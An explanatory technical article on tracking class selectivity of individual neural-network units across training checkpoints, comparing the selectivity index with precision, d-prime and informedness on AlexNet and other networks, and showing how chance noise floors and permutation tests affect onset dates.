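# Tracking how individual units in a neural network become class-selective during training

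## Units, checkpoints and the class selectivity index

A classifier is a neural network that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as goldfish, teapot and school bus. Layers of small computing elements, called units or neurons, turn the input into these scores. The weights, the adjustable numbers that link one layer to the next, start out random, so at first no unit has learned anything about teapots. By the end of training, some units have become class-selective, meaning that they produce large outputs for one class, for example teapots, and small outputs for nearly everything else.

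Selectivity must appear at some point during training, and saving copies of the network along the way lets researchers look for when each unit becomes selective. It is harder to tell whether the change is real, because a unit always has some class for which its average output is highest, if only by chance. Even an untrained network therefore gets selectivity scores above zero.

### Units and activations

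A unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function called the nonlinearity. Image classifiers usually use ReLU (rectified linear unit), which changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The function's output is the unit's activation for that input.

Convolutional layers need one more step. Each small filter in such a layer slides across the image and produces a number at every position, forming a grid called a channel or feature map. Researchers who want one activation per channel average over the grid. In the classifiers that Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained for *Convergent Learning* (2015), the first layer has 96 channels of 55 × 55 positions each, so averaging would reduce each channel from 3,025 numbers to one. A strong response to a small object in one corner can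 then give the same average as a faint response everywhere. But averaging lets researchers treat a channel as a unit like any other, and papers in this field use "unit", "neuron", "channel" and "filter" more or less interchangeably.

### The class selectivity index

Take a set of labelled images and average a unit's activation over all the images of one class. The result is the class-conditional mean, and a unit has one for every class. The class with the largest is the unit's preferred class. Write m_max for that largest mean and m_rest for the mean over all the other classes. The selectivity index is then

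SI = (m_max − m_rest) / (m_max + m_rest + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant. Neuroscientists had long used indices of this form to describe how differently a brain cell fires for different stimuli. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, brought the idea to deep networks, mainly to ask whether removing selective units does any damage. Their formula had no ε. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, added one of 10⁻⁷ to deal with dead units, which output zero for everything and would otherwise give zero divided by zero.

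Suppose a network sorts images into ten classes, and one of its units has a mean activation of 3.0 for its preferred class and 1.0 for each of the other nine. Then m_rest is 1.0 and SI = (3.0 − 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit has the same mean activation for every class (or is dead) and 1 if it is active for only one class.

The index depends only on the ratio of the two means, as long as they are large compared with ε. A ratio of 3 to 1 gives 0.5, even when the means are as small as 0.03 and 0.01. A ratio of 9 to 1 gives 0.8, and 19 to 1 gives 0.9. A slow rise from 0.8 to 0.9 late in training therefore means the ratio has more than doubled, though the curve can easily be misread as showing that the unit has nearly stopped changing.

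Values below 1 also depend on the number of classes. A unit that responds equally to two classes and to no others has an index of 0.8 when there are ten classes, but 0.998 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which many of these networks train. A unit that responds equally to 100 of the 1,000 classes still scores 0.82, although it doesn't single out any one class. A unit that responds equally to five classes out of ten separates them cleanly into two halves but scores only 0.38, less than the three-to-one unit above. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged a related limitation, that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low index.

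The formula also assumes that activations are never negative, so researchers measure them after the ReLU. Before the ReLU, a unit could have means of 1.0 and −0.9, and its index would be 19.

Another measure has nearly the same name as SI. The "class selectivity index" in *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) is based on the labels of the images that activate a unit most, so its values are not comparable with SI values.

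### Following the index through training

The procedure itself is simple.

1. Save checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of all the network's weights at a known step, and a step is one update of those weights. Include step 0, the untrained network, since every later value needs something to stand against.
2. Fix a probe set: labelled inputs that the network never trains on, exactly the same ones for every checkpoint. If the images changed between checkpoints, a bump in the curve could come from the images. If they were training images, a unit could look selective because the network had memorised those particular pictures.
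3. Load each checkpoint, run the probe set through it and record the activations of the same layer after the nonlinearity, averaging each channel over its positions.
4. Compute the class-conditional means of every unit.
5. Store the SI and the preferred class. A unit can score 0.5 for teapots at one checkpoint and 0.5 for school buses at the next, and its SI curve alone would be perfectly flat.
6. Plot one curve per unit, next to the average of the layer.

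Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ten copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet for 90 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Before training and after every epoch, they computed the class selectivity index (SI) of each channel in the network's main building blocks over the 50,000 validation images. That is 50 images per class, and the fewer images used to compute each class mean, the more selectivity can arise by chance.

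Leavitt and Morcos left the final layer out of their analyses. Its units output the class scores, so they must be class-selective if the network works at all.

Where Ranadive and colleagues stop short of the full procedure is the last step. Their published curves are averages over layers or over groups of layers. An average is a fair answer to the question of how selective a layer is, but it can conceal almost anything about single units. Here is an invented layer of four:

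| | Step 1,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Unit B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Unit C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Unit D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Layer average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Unit A becomes selective, unit B loses its selectivity, and units C and D move in opposite directions and then back. The average in the bottom row stays the same, so someone who saw only that row would conclude that nothing changed after step 1,000.

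Real networks show the same cancellation between layers. *IRIS* (2026) followed a large vision transformer, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, through its public checkpoints and measured selectivity for edge orientation rather than class. Early and middle layers ended with more orientation-selective units than in the untrained network, while deep layers lost selectivity. In an average over the whole network, the gains would offset the losses.

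### Which unit is which

A curve for a single unit makes sense only if the unit at step 5,000 is the same one as at step 1,000. Researchers can follow a unit by its index within one training run because each unit has its own row of incoming weights, which each step changes slightly, and the rows are never reordered. *TopK Language Models* (2025) follows one hidden dimension of a language model this way and shows it coming to respond to "work" during training.

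A unit with the same index number at two checkpoints may not respond to the same things at both. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, tracked the 147,456 neurons of one code-writing language model by index number and listed the 5% that responded most to each of 169 elements of the Python language. Measuring the same checkpoint twice with freshly drawn prompts changed about 16% of a list. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps near the end of training, roughly another 30% dropped out. These results come from one model and a single-author preprint, but measuring a checkpoint twice is useful for anyone plotting a unit-level curve because it shows how much change appears without any training.

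Across runs the index means nothing. Researchers often repeat a training run with a different seed, the number that sets the random starting weights and usually also the order of the data, and it is tempting to look up unit 17 in both runs. The trouble is that hidden units are interchangeable. Swap two units of a layer, each with all its incoming and outgoing weights, and the network computes exactly what it did before. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, write this out for a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂η(W₁x), where W₁ holds the incoming weights, W₂ the outgoing ones and η is the nonlinearity. For any matrix P that reorders the units,

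W₂Pᵀ η(P W₁x) = W₂ η(W₁x).

Training does not favour any ordering of the units within a layer. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves that a network that starts from reordered weights ends at the reordered version of the same solution, so when the starting weights within each layer are independent draws from one distribution, every ordering is equally likely. The random starting weights determine which unit learns which feature. Even if two runs learned exactly the same features in a layer of 256 units, the probability that unit 17 had the same one in both would be 1 in 256. Bürgin and colleagues also study layers in which, unlike in ordinary ones, the designer fixes some weights in advance. In those layers, a feature can appear in the same unit run after run.

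Researchers who want to compare single units across seeds have to match them by their activations or by their weights. Li and colleagues trained four networks from different random starts, correlated the activations of every unit in one network with those of every unit in another over the ImageNet validation images, and paired the best matches. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3, which means that some units had no real counterpart. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) instead combines each unit's incoming and outgoing weights into one list and searches for the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total mismatch.

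Matching does not work for every unit. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five small language models trained from different seeds and counted a neuron as matched if its correlation was at least 0.5 above the baseline from a randomly rotated copy of the layer. About 4.7% of neurons passed at step 100,000 and 5.7% at step 300,000. Most units therefore have no counterpart in the other run whose curve could be compared with theirs. The distribution does carry over between seeds, such as the share of a layer's units above some SI or the step at which that share starts to rise.

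### Where to put the checkpoints

A selectivity curve can show which two checkpoints a change happened between, but not exactly when it happened. Ranadive and colleagues found that selectivity rises sharply within the first epoch, which is about 5,000 steps on ImageNet at their batch size of 256 images. This rise happens between the first two points of the plot, so its shape is unknown.

Saving a checkpoint every hundred steps to the end would fix this but take a lot of storage, mostly for stretches where little happens. The common compromise is to space checkpoints logarithmically, so that each comes at a fixed multiple of the step before. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released a family of language models with 154 checkpoints each: step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps to 143,000. Eleven of the 154 fall in the first 0.4% of training.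 Researchers often use only some of the later checkpoints. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), for instance, uses 19, spaced roughly evenly in the logarithm of the step.

Evidence suggests that logarithmic checkpoint spacing suits how networks change. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine further seeds for each of five Pythia sizes and found the same two learning phases throughout, one from about step 1,000 to 10,000 and one from 10,000 to 100,000. The phases are equally wide on a logarithmic axis, although the earlier one takes up only 6% of the run. Public models with sparse early checkpoints are of little use for studying that phase. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examined changes around step 1,000, so it excluded TinyLlama, whose first intermediate checkpoint is at step 5,000, and SmolLM3, which has one only every 40,000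 steps.

Logarithmic spacing leaves very wide gaps between checkpoints late in training. In the later part of Wilam's record, the gaps grow from 5,000 to 91,000 steps. Two neighbouring checkpoints late in training may differ more than two early ones simply because more training separates them, so Wilam compares pairs of checkpoints that are about the same distance apart.

The choice of checkpoints can also bias the result. With 154 to choose from, it is not hard to find three that make a unit's rise look sudden. To prevent this, *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) writes down a selection rule before training the networks for its main test. It scans each run every 100 steps, measuring loss, accuracy and the size of the weights without saving checkpoints, and applies the rule to those measurements. It then retrains the network from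 the same seed, saves only the chosen steps, and aborts if the weights don't match the scan. This requires a second training run, which takes little compute for a small classifier but is infeasible for a large language model.

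## Different selectivity measures applied to the same AlexNet units

Even after the checkpoints are chosen, the step at which a unit becomes selective depends on the measure. The selectivity index (SI) is one of many, and a unit with a high SI can score near zero on another measure for the same images. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures on thousands of units in AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional neural network (CNN) that ends in three fully connected layers. They used a fully trained network, so the paper doesn't show how selectivity changes during training, but the same measures can be computed at every checkpoint.

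Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They used these to record 233 of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer, conv5, and 2,738 of the 4,096 units in fc6 and 2,239 of the 4,096 in fc7, which are both fully connected layers. Keeping only correctly classified images is fine for a single finished network, but the probe set would change at every checkpoint if the same rule were applied during training. Almost no images would be left at step 0, when a 1,000-class network is right about once in a thousand images.

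### Definitions of the measures

Localist selectivity is the strictest measure. A unit is localist for a class if every image of that class activates it more strongly than any image of any other class. Such units are also called grandmother cells, after the idea of a brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Gale and colleagues found none in the three layers. They also used a graded version, recall at perfect precision, which is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more strongly than every image from the other classes, so a localist unit scores 1.

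Top-N precision depends only on the images that activate a unit most. With N set to 60, it is the share of those 60 images that belong to the most common class among them. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues proposed that a unit scoring above 0.75 is an "object detector", though in their version people named what the images had in common.

Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) is the same as the SI, except that Gale and colleagues average over all the other images together, so larger classes count for more. The two formulas give the same value when all classes are the same size.

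The remaining measures come from signal detection theory, which treats the unit as a yes-or-no detector. An image counts as a "yes" if the unit's activation exceeds a chosen threshold. The hit rate is the share of preferred-class images above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images above it. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and maximum informedness is its highest value over all thresholds and classes.

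Another way to combine the two rates is d-prime:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If the activations for the preferred class and for everything else both follow normal curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the two peaks, and moving the threshold does not change it. A unit that cannot tell the preferred class from the rest has a d′ of 0.

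### The same unit with ten classes and with a thousand

Suppose there are ten classes of 100 images each, and a unit exceeds its threshold on 60 images of its preferred class and on 10 of each other class. Its hit rate is 0.60 and its false-alarm rate is 90/900 = 0.10. The corresponding z-scores are 0.25 and −1.28, so d′, the difference between them, is about 1.5. Of the 150 images above the threshold, 60 belong to the preferred class, so the unit's precision is 0.40.

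Now keep the rates and change the probe set to 1,000 classes of 50 images.

| | 10 classes of 100 | 1,000 classes of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred-class images above threshold | 60 of 100 | 30 of 50 |
| Other images above threshold | 90 of 900 | 4,995 of 49,950 |
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Informedness | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.006 |

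The unit separates its class from the others as well as before, but its precision has dropped below 1% because the other images now outnumber the preferred class by 999 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Precision at a threshold is therefore hard to compare between networks with different numbers of classes, and a very low value in a 1,000-class network doesn't by itself mean that the unit discriminates badly.

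### The Monarch butterfly units

Unit 1199 of layer fc6 looks like a butterfly detector. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show Monarch butterflies, for a precision of 0.98, and its SI is 0.92. But the correctly classified images include 1,241 Monarchs, so the top 60 contain only 5% of them. Another 72 Monarchs leave the unit at exactly zero. Gale and colleagues give enough counts to work out the rates at two thresholds:

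| Image counts as a "yes" if | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| activation is above zero | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| it is among the top 60 | 0.05 | about 0.000001 | 0.98 | 3.0 |

Changing the threshold can move the same unit's precision from 1% to 98%. Top-60 precision is misleading here because it leaves out the other 1,182 Monarch images, and the score would be the same if none of them activated the unit.

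The SI does use every image, but it is misleading because about 83% of them leave this unit at zero. The mean activation for Monarchs is 39.2, so an SI of 0.92 implies a mean of about 1.6 for everything else. That mean is low mostly because of the zeros, even though some 120,000 images of other things activate the unit. Among the images that activate it, the mean for Monarchs is only about four times the mean for everything else, which would give an SI near 0.6.

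The pattern holds across the network. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units have an SI above 0.9, but only 14 have a precision above 0.9. The highest SI of any hidden unit is 0.94, yet only 11 of that unit's top 100 images belong to its preferred class. Another unit, in fc6, has an SI of 0.93 with only one image from its preferred class in the top 100. Across all units, the SI has a correlation of 0.38 with precision, 0.14 with maximum informedness, and 0.09 with a version of recall that tolerates 5% of images from other classes.

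A unit can have a high SI for more than one class. Gale and colleagues recomputed the index for each unit's second-best class, and the average in fc7 fell only from 0.848 to 0.831. One unit scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activate it most is orangutans.

The units look much less selective when measured by recall at perfect precision. The best unit in the network reaches 0.08, again for Monarchs, with an SI of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97. But the measure is harsh, because with 720,000 images from other classes, a single odd or mislabelled photograph near the top of the ranking is enough to ruin a unit's score.

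The paper's false-alarm figures need some care. The unit with the highest maximum informedness, 0.91, also prefers Monarchs, and Gale and colleagues report a false-alarm rate above 99% for it. By their own definition that is impossible: informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a score of 0.91 caps the false-alarm rate at 0.09. What they describe is the share of images above the threshold that aren't Monarchs, which is one minus precision. (Even this share can't exceed about 98% with 1,241 Monarchs among 721,536 images, so the published figure seems slightly too high.)

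Much of that share is due to the rarity of Monarchs, which make up 0.17% of the images. Even if a unit exceeded the threshold for every Monarch and only 1% of other images, about 85% of its above-threshold images would come from other classes. Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors, though they concede that how selective a unit must be to count as one is a question of terminology. Unit 1199 separates Monarchs from other images far better than chance, but its activity doesn't reliably indicate that an image shows a Monarch.

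Human judgement doesn't reliably show which class a unit is selective for either. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers synthetic images generated to activate one unit as strongly as possible. In conv5 and fc6, fewer than 5% of units had images in which at least 80% of viewers saw a recognisable object. Among those few, the object people named matched the class with the highest SI for none of the conv5 units and 19% of the fc6 units, compared with 95% for output units. Everyone saw dogs in the images for one conv5 channel, and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but its highest SI was for the class "monitor".

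### Bus detectors in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet

AlexNet is an old network, so Gale and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on two later ones, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They tested 49 channels rather than a broad sample of units. An earlier study had labelled these channels as bus detectors because they were active in areas that overlapped with the part of the image showing a bus. Some of the networks had trained on ImageNet and others on Places-365, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and forests. The researchers tested the channels on 100 images from each ImageNet class, including 300 images of three kinds of bus.

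All 49 channels had a higher mean activation for buses than for other images. None had a precision above 0.58 over its top 100 images, and nine had no buses in their top 100.

Two of the VGG-16 channels show how far the measures can diverge:

| | Channel 20 | Channel 131 |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Buses in the top 100 images | 53 | 8 |
| Buses that activate it at all | 99.0% | 93.7% |
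| Other images that activate it at all | 49.1% | 22.3% |

Channels 20 and 131 have nearly the same SI. Channel 20 has much higher precision, but channel 131 has higher informedness (hit rate minus false-alarm rate) at a threshold of zero, 0.71 against 0.50. Both channels came from a list of supposed detectors, so they can't show how common strong bus selectivity is in either network.

### Where the selectivity index breaks down

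The index can be too high for a unit that is nearly always silent. Gale and colleagues constructed a unit that responds to one image out of 1,000 and to nothing else. Its SI is 1, the same as a perfect grandmother cell's, because its mean for the other classes is zero.

Real networks contain such units. In the doctoral thesis *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, Martin (2021), one of Gale's co-authors, measured 9,547 units in small fully connected networks and found one that responded to only a single image of a handwritten digit. Its SI and precision were both 1.0, but its maximum informedness was below 0.01. This unit was an extreme case, but 11% of the units were silent on at least 99% of the images.

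The opposite failure affects units that carry information about many classes. Another of Martin's units, in a network that sorts pictures of clothing, outputs its maximum for nine of the ten classes and zero for the tenth. It identifies the tenth class perfectly, but its SI is 0.07. Gale and colleagues constructed a similar example, in which a unit responds strongly to everything but 0.1 more strongly to one class. The images that activate it most all come from that class, but its SI is 0.06.

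This can affect comparisons of whole networks. Morcos and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with and without batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. The networks with batch normalization had much lower SI values but higher mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. Batch normalization makes each unit carry information about several classes, but someone looking only at the SI would conclude that it removes class information from the units.

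Measuring after the nonlinearity doesn't keep negative activations out of the formula in every network. Many newer ones, transformers in particular, use GELU in place of ReLU. GELU multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. As *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) shows, the result is negative for every negative input. It never falls far below zero: *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) puts the minimum at about −0.17. That is still enough to ruin the index. If a unit has a mean of 0.2 for its preferred class and −0.1 for the others, then

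SI = (0.2 − (−0.1)) / (0.2 + (−0.1)) = 0.3 / 0.1 = 3.

With means of 0.1 and −0.2, the SI is −3, although the gap between the classes is the same. With 0.1 and −0.1, the denominator is only the tiny constant ε, and the SI is two million. A curve over checkpoints could jump between such values while the unit hardly changes. Hit rates, false-alarm rates and d′ don't have this problem, because a threshold works just as well on negative numbers.

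They do share a weakness with the SI when classes are rare. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures of how well a concept, such as "dog", describes what a unit responds to. In one test they deleted half of the concept's labels at random, which should lower the score because the description then covers only half of what activates the unit. In the other they doubled the number of labels by adding wrong ones.

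Only five measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The plain difference between the two mean activations, which is the top half of the SI formula, failed when labels were missing. (Their terms are the reverse of Gale's: what they call recall is Gale's precision, and their precision is Gale's hit rate.)

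Oikarinen and colleagues did not test the SI, but it would barely change if half of the Monarchs lost their label. The mean for the remaining half would stay about the same, and the unlabelled ones would have little effect on the mean for the 720,000 other images. The SI of unit 1199 would fall from 0.920 to about 0.918. Its hit rate would stay the same on average, and its false-alarm rate would hardly change. So a unit that responds to every kind of butterfly can score just as well for "Monarch" as one that responds only to Monarchs.

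Correlation was the best of the measures at identifying the right concept for units whose function was known, such as the output units of a classifier. For class selectivity, this means correlating a unit's activation with a label that is 1 for the class and 0 for everything else.

### Four criteria for face selectivity

Neuroscientists also choose among several measures when they look for cells that respond to faces. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, applied four of these measures to a VGG-16 trained on both face recognition and object classification. They used a standard set of neuroscience test images and measured activations after the ReLU.

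- The face selectivity index has the same form as the SI, with faces against all non-faces. The cutoff was 0.3, roughly a response to faces twice as strong as to other things.
- The d′ criterion required a value above 0.65.
- The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the order of the activations rather than their size, had to show a preference for faces at p < 0.001.
- A series of t-tests compared faces with each other category separately, and a unit had to pass all of them at p < 0.05 after a correction for multiple testing.

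Lado and Dobs scored both single positions within a feature map and whole channels. Across the five layers they examined, up to 20% of single positions were face-selective by the index, compared with no more than 3% by any other measure. For whole channels, d′ gave the highest share, up to 35%. Summarising a channel by its average over positions always gave fewer selective channels than using its maximum. Only the index showed a clear rise in selectivity from early to late layers.

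They also ranked the channels by how much damage removing each one did. The index agreed best with this ranking, but the correlation was only 0.29 in absolute value. In another test, a simple classifier had to recognise 100 people from the activations of 96 channels, and it did about equally well whichever criterion was used to select them. Several sets of channels evidently contain enough information about faces, so good recognition doesn't show that the selected channels are the ones the network relies on.

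Lado and Dobs measured how similarly the four criteria ranked the units in a second network, before and after training. From the middle layers onward, the rankings agreed more after training. The choice of measure therefore matters most at early checkpoints, where researchers look for the onset of selectivity. The study is a short conference paper on one category and one architecture, and it measures agreement only before and after training, so it can't show when the agreement improves.

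### How the measure moves the date

An invented unit illustrates the effect on dates. The probe set again has ten classes of 100 images. The unit outputs 1 above its threshold and 0 below it, so its mean output equals its hit rate on the target class and its false-alarm rate on the other classes. At step 5,000, it is identical to the unit in the worked example above.

| Step | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | SI | d′ | Precision | Informedness |
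|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 5,000 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 20,000 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 2.3 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 3.7 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The unit counts as selective by step 1,000 with a cutoff of 0.5 on the SI or 0.65 on d′, although it still misses 90% of the images in its preferred class. With Zhou's cutoff of 0.75, applied here to precision at the threshold, or an SI cutoff of 0.9, it doesn't count as selective until step 20,000. It doesn't detect at least 90% of the images in its class until step 100,000. The curves also differ in shape. Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, the SI barely changes, while informedness rises from 0.08 to 0.50.

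Counts of selective units depend just as heavily on the cutoff. Among the 3,529 units in Martin's networks for handwritten digits, 1,403 had a precision above 0.75, but only six separated one class completely from all the others. None of the six did so by a gap of more than half the activation range, which was the standard Bowers and colleagues set for localist units in 2014. That group later used gaps of 0.1 and 0.3, so its counts are not comparable across papers.

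Different measures can also show opposite trends. As the number of hidden units in Martin's networks grew from 20 to 400, average maximum informedness fell from 0.90 to 0.72, while average SI rose from 0.72 to 0.80, although the rise in SI was not statistically significant. The same could happen during training, with one measure showing selectivity increasing and another showing it decreasing.

A fixed threshold on raw activations can mislead because a unit's outputs can grow during training. If every activation doubles, the SI stays the same, but more images of every class pass the threshold, so the hit rate rises without any change in what the unit distinguishes. Maximum informedness avoids this problem by using the best threshold at each checkpoint. It also uses the best class at each checkpoint, which may not be the class with the highest mean activation. For one of Martin's clothing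 units, the SI, precision and maximum informedness each gave a different preferred class. A curve of maximum informedness therefore needs its class recorded at every checkpoint, because the preferred class stored with the SI may be wrong for it.

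## How much selectivity chance and an untrained network produce

Chance alone can raise a unit's selectivity index (SI) above zero, by an amount that depends on the probe set and on how unevenly the unit fires. An SI of 0.3 can be strong evidence of class information with one probe set but could easily arise by chance with another.

### The noise floor of the selectivity index

A unit whose output is unrelated to the image's class has mean activation μ and standard deviation σ (how far single activations typically lie from the mean), and c is the ratio σ/μ. The unit's mean activation over the n images of one class typically differs from μ by about σ/√n, so using four times as many images halves the difference.

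The unit has one such mean for each of the K classes, and the SI uses the largest. If the class means follow a normal curve, the largest exceeds μ by about m_K × σ/√n, where m_K is the expected maximum of K random draws from a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. As a fraction of μ, the excess is

δ = c · m_K / √n

The mean for the other classes stays close to μ. So m_max is about μ(1 + δ), m_rest is about μ, and

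SI ≈ δ / (2 + δ)

With 1,000 classes of 50 images and c = 1, δ is 3.24/7.07 = 0.46 and the SI is about 0.19. A unit with c = 3 gets 0.41. These are the noise floors for the ImageNet validation images that Ranadive and colleagues used. Other probe sets have very different ones:

| Probe set | Noise floor at c = 1 | Noise floor at c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 classes of 100 images | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 10 classes of 1,000 images | 0.03 | 0.08 |
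| 1,000 classes of 50 images | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 classes of 1,000 images | 0.05 | 0.13 |

(The values for 10 classes allow for a small drop in m_rest: if one class mean is above μ, the other nine must average slightly less than μ.)

This objection doesn't apply to AlexNet's Monarch butterfly unit, which has an SI of 0.92. Gale and colleagues had about 720 images per class, which puts the floor near 0.15 at c = 3.

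### Units that fire rarely

The ratio c depends largely on how often a unit is active. If a unit outputs the same positive value on a share p of the images and zero on the rest, then c = √((1 − p)/p). Such a unit has c = 1 if it is active on half the images and c = 3 if it is active on a tenth.

For such a unit it is possible to check the normal approximation, because the number of active images in a class follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. With 1,000 classes of 50 images:

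| Share of images that activate the unit | c | SI from the formula | SI from the binomial distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.9 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The formula works well for the unit that fires on half the images but gets worse as firing becomes rarer. When a unit fires on 1 in 100 images, the classes average 0.5 active images each, but the highest count among the thousand classes is usually four. Activations in a real network are also skewed in size, with many small values and a few very large ones, so the formula is only a rough guide to the floor.

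Suppose a unit is active on half the images at step 1,000 and on a tenth of them at step 20,000, with no relation to the class at either checkpoint. Its SI still rises from 0.18 to 0.44, only because it is active on fewer images. Plotted over training, this rise looks just like that of a unit learning a class.

### Measuring the floor instead of deriving it

Because c changes during training, each unit needs its own noise floor at each checkpoint. The permuted-label baseline provides one without assumptions about the shape of the activations.

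1. Record the unit's activation on every probe image at one checkpoint.
2. Shuffle the labels among the images. The activations and the class sizes stay the same, but any link between them disappears.
3. Choose the preferred class again and recompute the SI. It would be a mistake to keep the original preferred class, since the luck comes from picking the largest of many means.
4. Repeat the shuffle, say 1,000 times. The average of the shuffled SIs estimates the noise floor, and their 95th percentile is a value that a unit without class information exceeds 5% of the time.
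5. Do the same at every other checkpoint.

The shuffles also give a p-value, the probability of an SI at least this high if the labels don't matter. If b of B shuffled values reach the real one, then

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes tests of this kind for interpretability methods in general. It explains that adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level. Without the extra 1, a unit whose selectivity exceeded that of all 1,000 shuffles would get a p-value of exactly zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

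Split-half scoring removes the selectivity that arises by chance instead of estimating it. The researcher chooses the preferred class on one half of each class's images and computes the SI for that class on the other half. A class that stands out by chance in the first half has no advantage in the second, so a unit without class information scores about zero on average, and often slightly below. The method works well for a layer's average but is noisy for a single unit. With 25 images per class in the scoring half and c = 1, the score of a unit without class information still varies by about 0.1 on either side of zero. A weakly selective unit can also score too low, because the researcher may choose the wrong class from the first half. If the two halves give different preferred classes for a unit, its class label is unreliable, whatever its SI.

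A bootstrap interval shows how precisely the probe set determines an SI. The researcher draws 50 images with replacement from the 50 in each class, so some images repeat and others are left out, then recomputes the SI. After many repetitions of both steps, the middle 95% of the recomputed SIs form the interval.

The bootstrap can make a unit look selective when it isn't if each round picks the largest class mean afresh. Chance differences between classes in the original images already raise the measured selectivity, and resampling raises it further. For the unit with c = 1 and a floor of 0.19, which has no class information, the bootstrap values centre on about 0.24 and the interval lies far from zero. Fixing the preferred class beforehand, on images outside the bootstrap, avoids the problem.

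The bootstrap is more useful for measuring changes in SI. To test whether a unit's SI rose between two checkpoints, a researcher can draw one set of images in each round, use it for both checkpoints, and compute the difference. The effect of an odd photograph that raises the SI at both checkpoints then largely cancels out. The interval accounts only for the choice of images, not for how the unit would have developed with another seed.

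### False dates

Say that a unit's onset is the first checkpoint at which its SI exceeds the 95th percentile of its shuffled values. A unit without class information has a 5% chance of crossing that line at any one checkpoint. Over 20 independent checkpoints, the probability of at least one crossing is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

so nearly two-thirds of such units get an onset date. Units that really become selective get wrong dates too. If one does so at the 15th checkpoint, there is a 51% chance that it has already crossed by accident at one of the 14 before, and the error is always towards too early a date.

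The checkpoints of one run are not independent, because they are tested on the same probe images and the weights change little between neighbouring checkpoints. A unit that crosses the threshold by chance therefore tends to stay above it for a while, and the chance of at least one false crossing is between 5% and 64%.

Testing more units produces more false positives. With a stricter 1% cutoff, about 20 units in a layer of 2,048 will still appear selective by chance at any single checkpoint, even if none carries class information. Over 20 independent checkpoints, about 370 will pass the cutoff at least once.

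The crudest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For a 5% chance of even one false alarm among 2,048 units, each unit needs a p-value below 0.000024, which takes at least about 41,000 shuffles under the formula above. Another method takes less computation. It applies each shuffle of the labels to the whole layer and records the layer's most extreme result, measured in standard deviations above each unit's own floor. The cutoff is the 95th percentile of these records, which at least one unit in the layer will exceed by chance only 5% of the time. Researchers who can accept a few false alarms often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false alarms among the units they flag.

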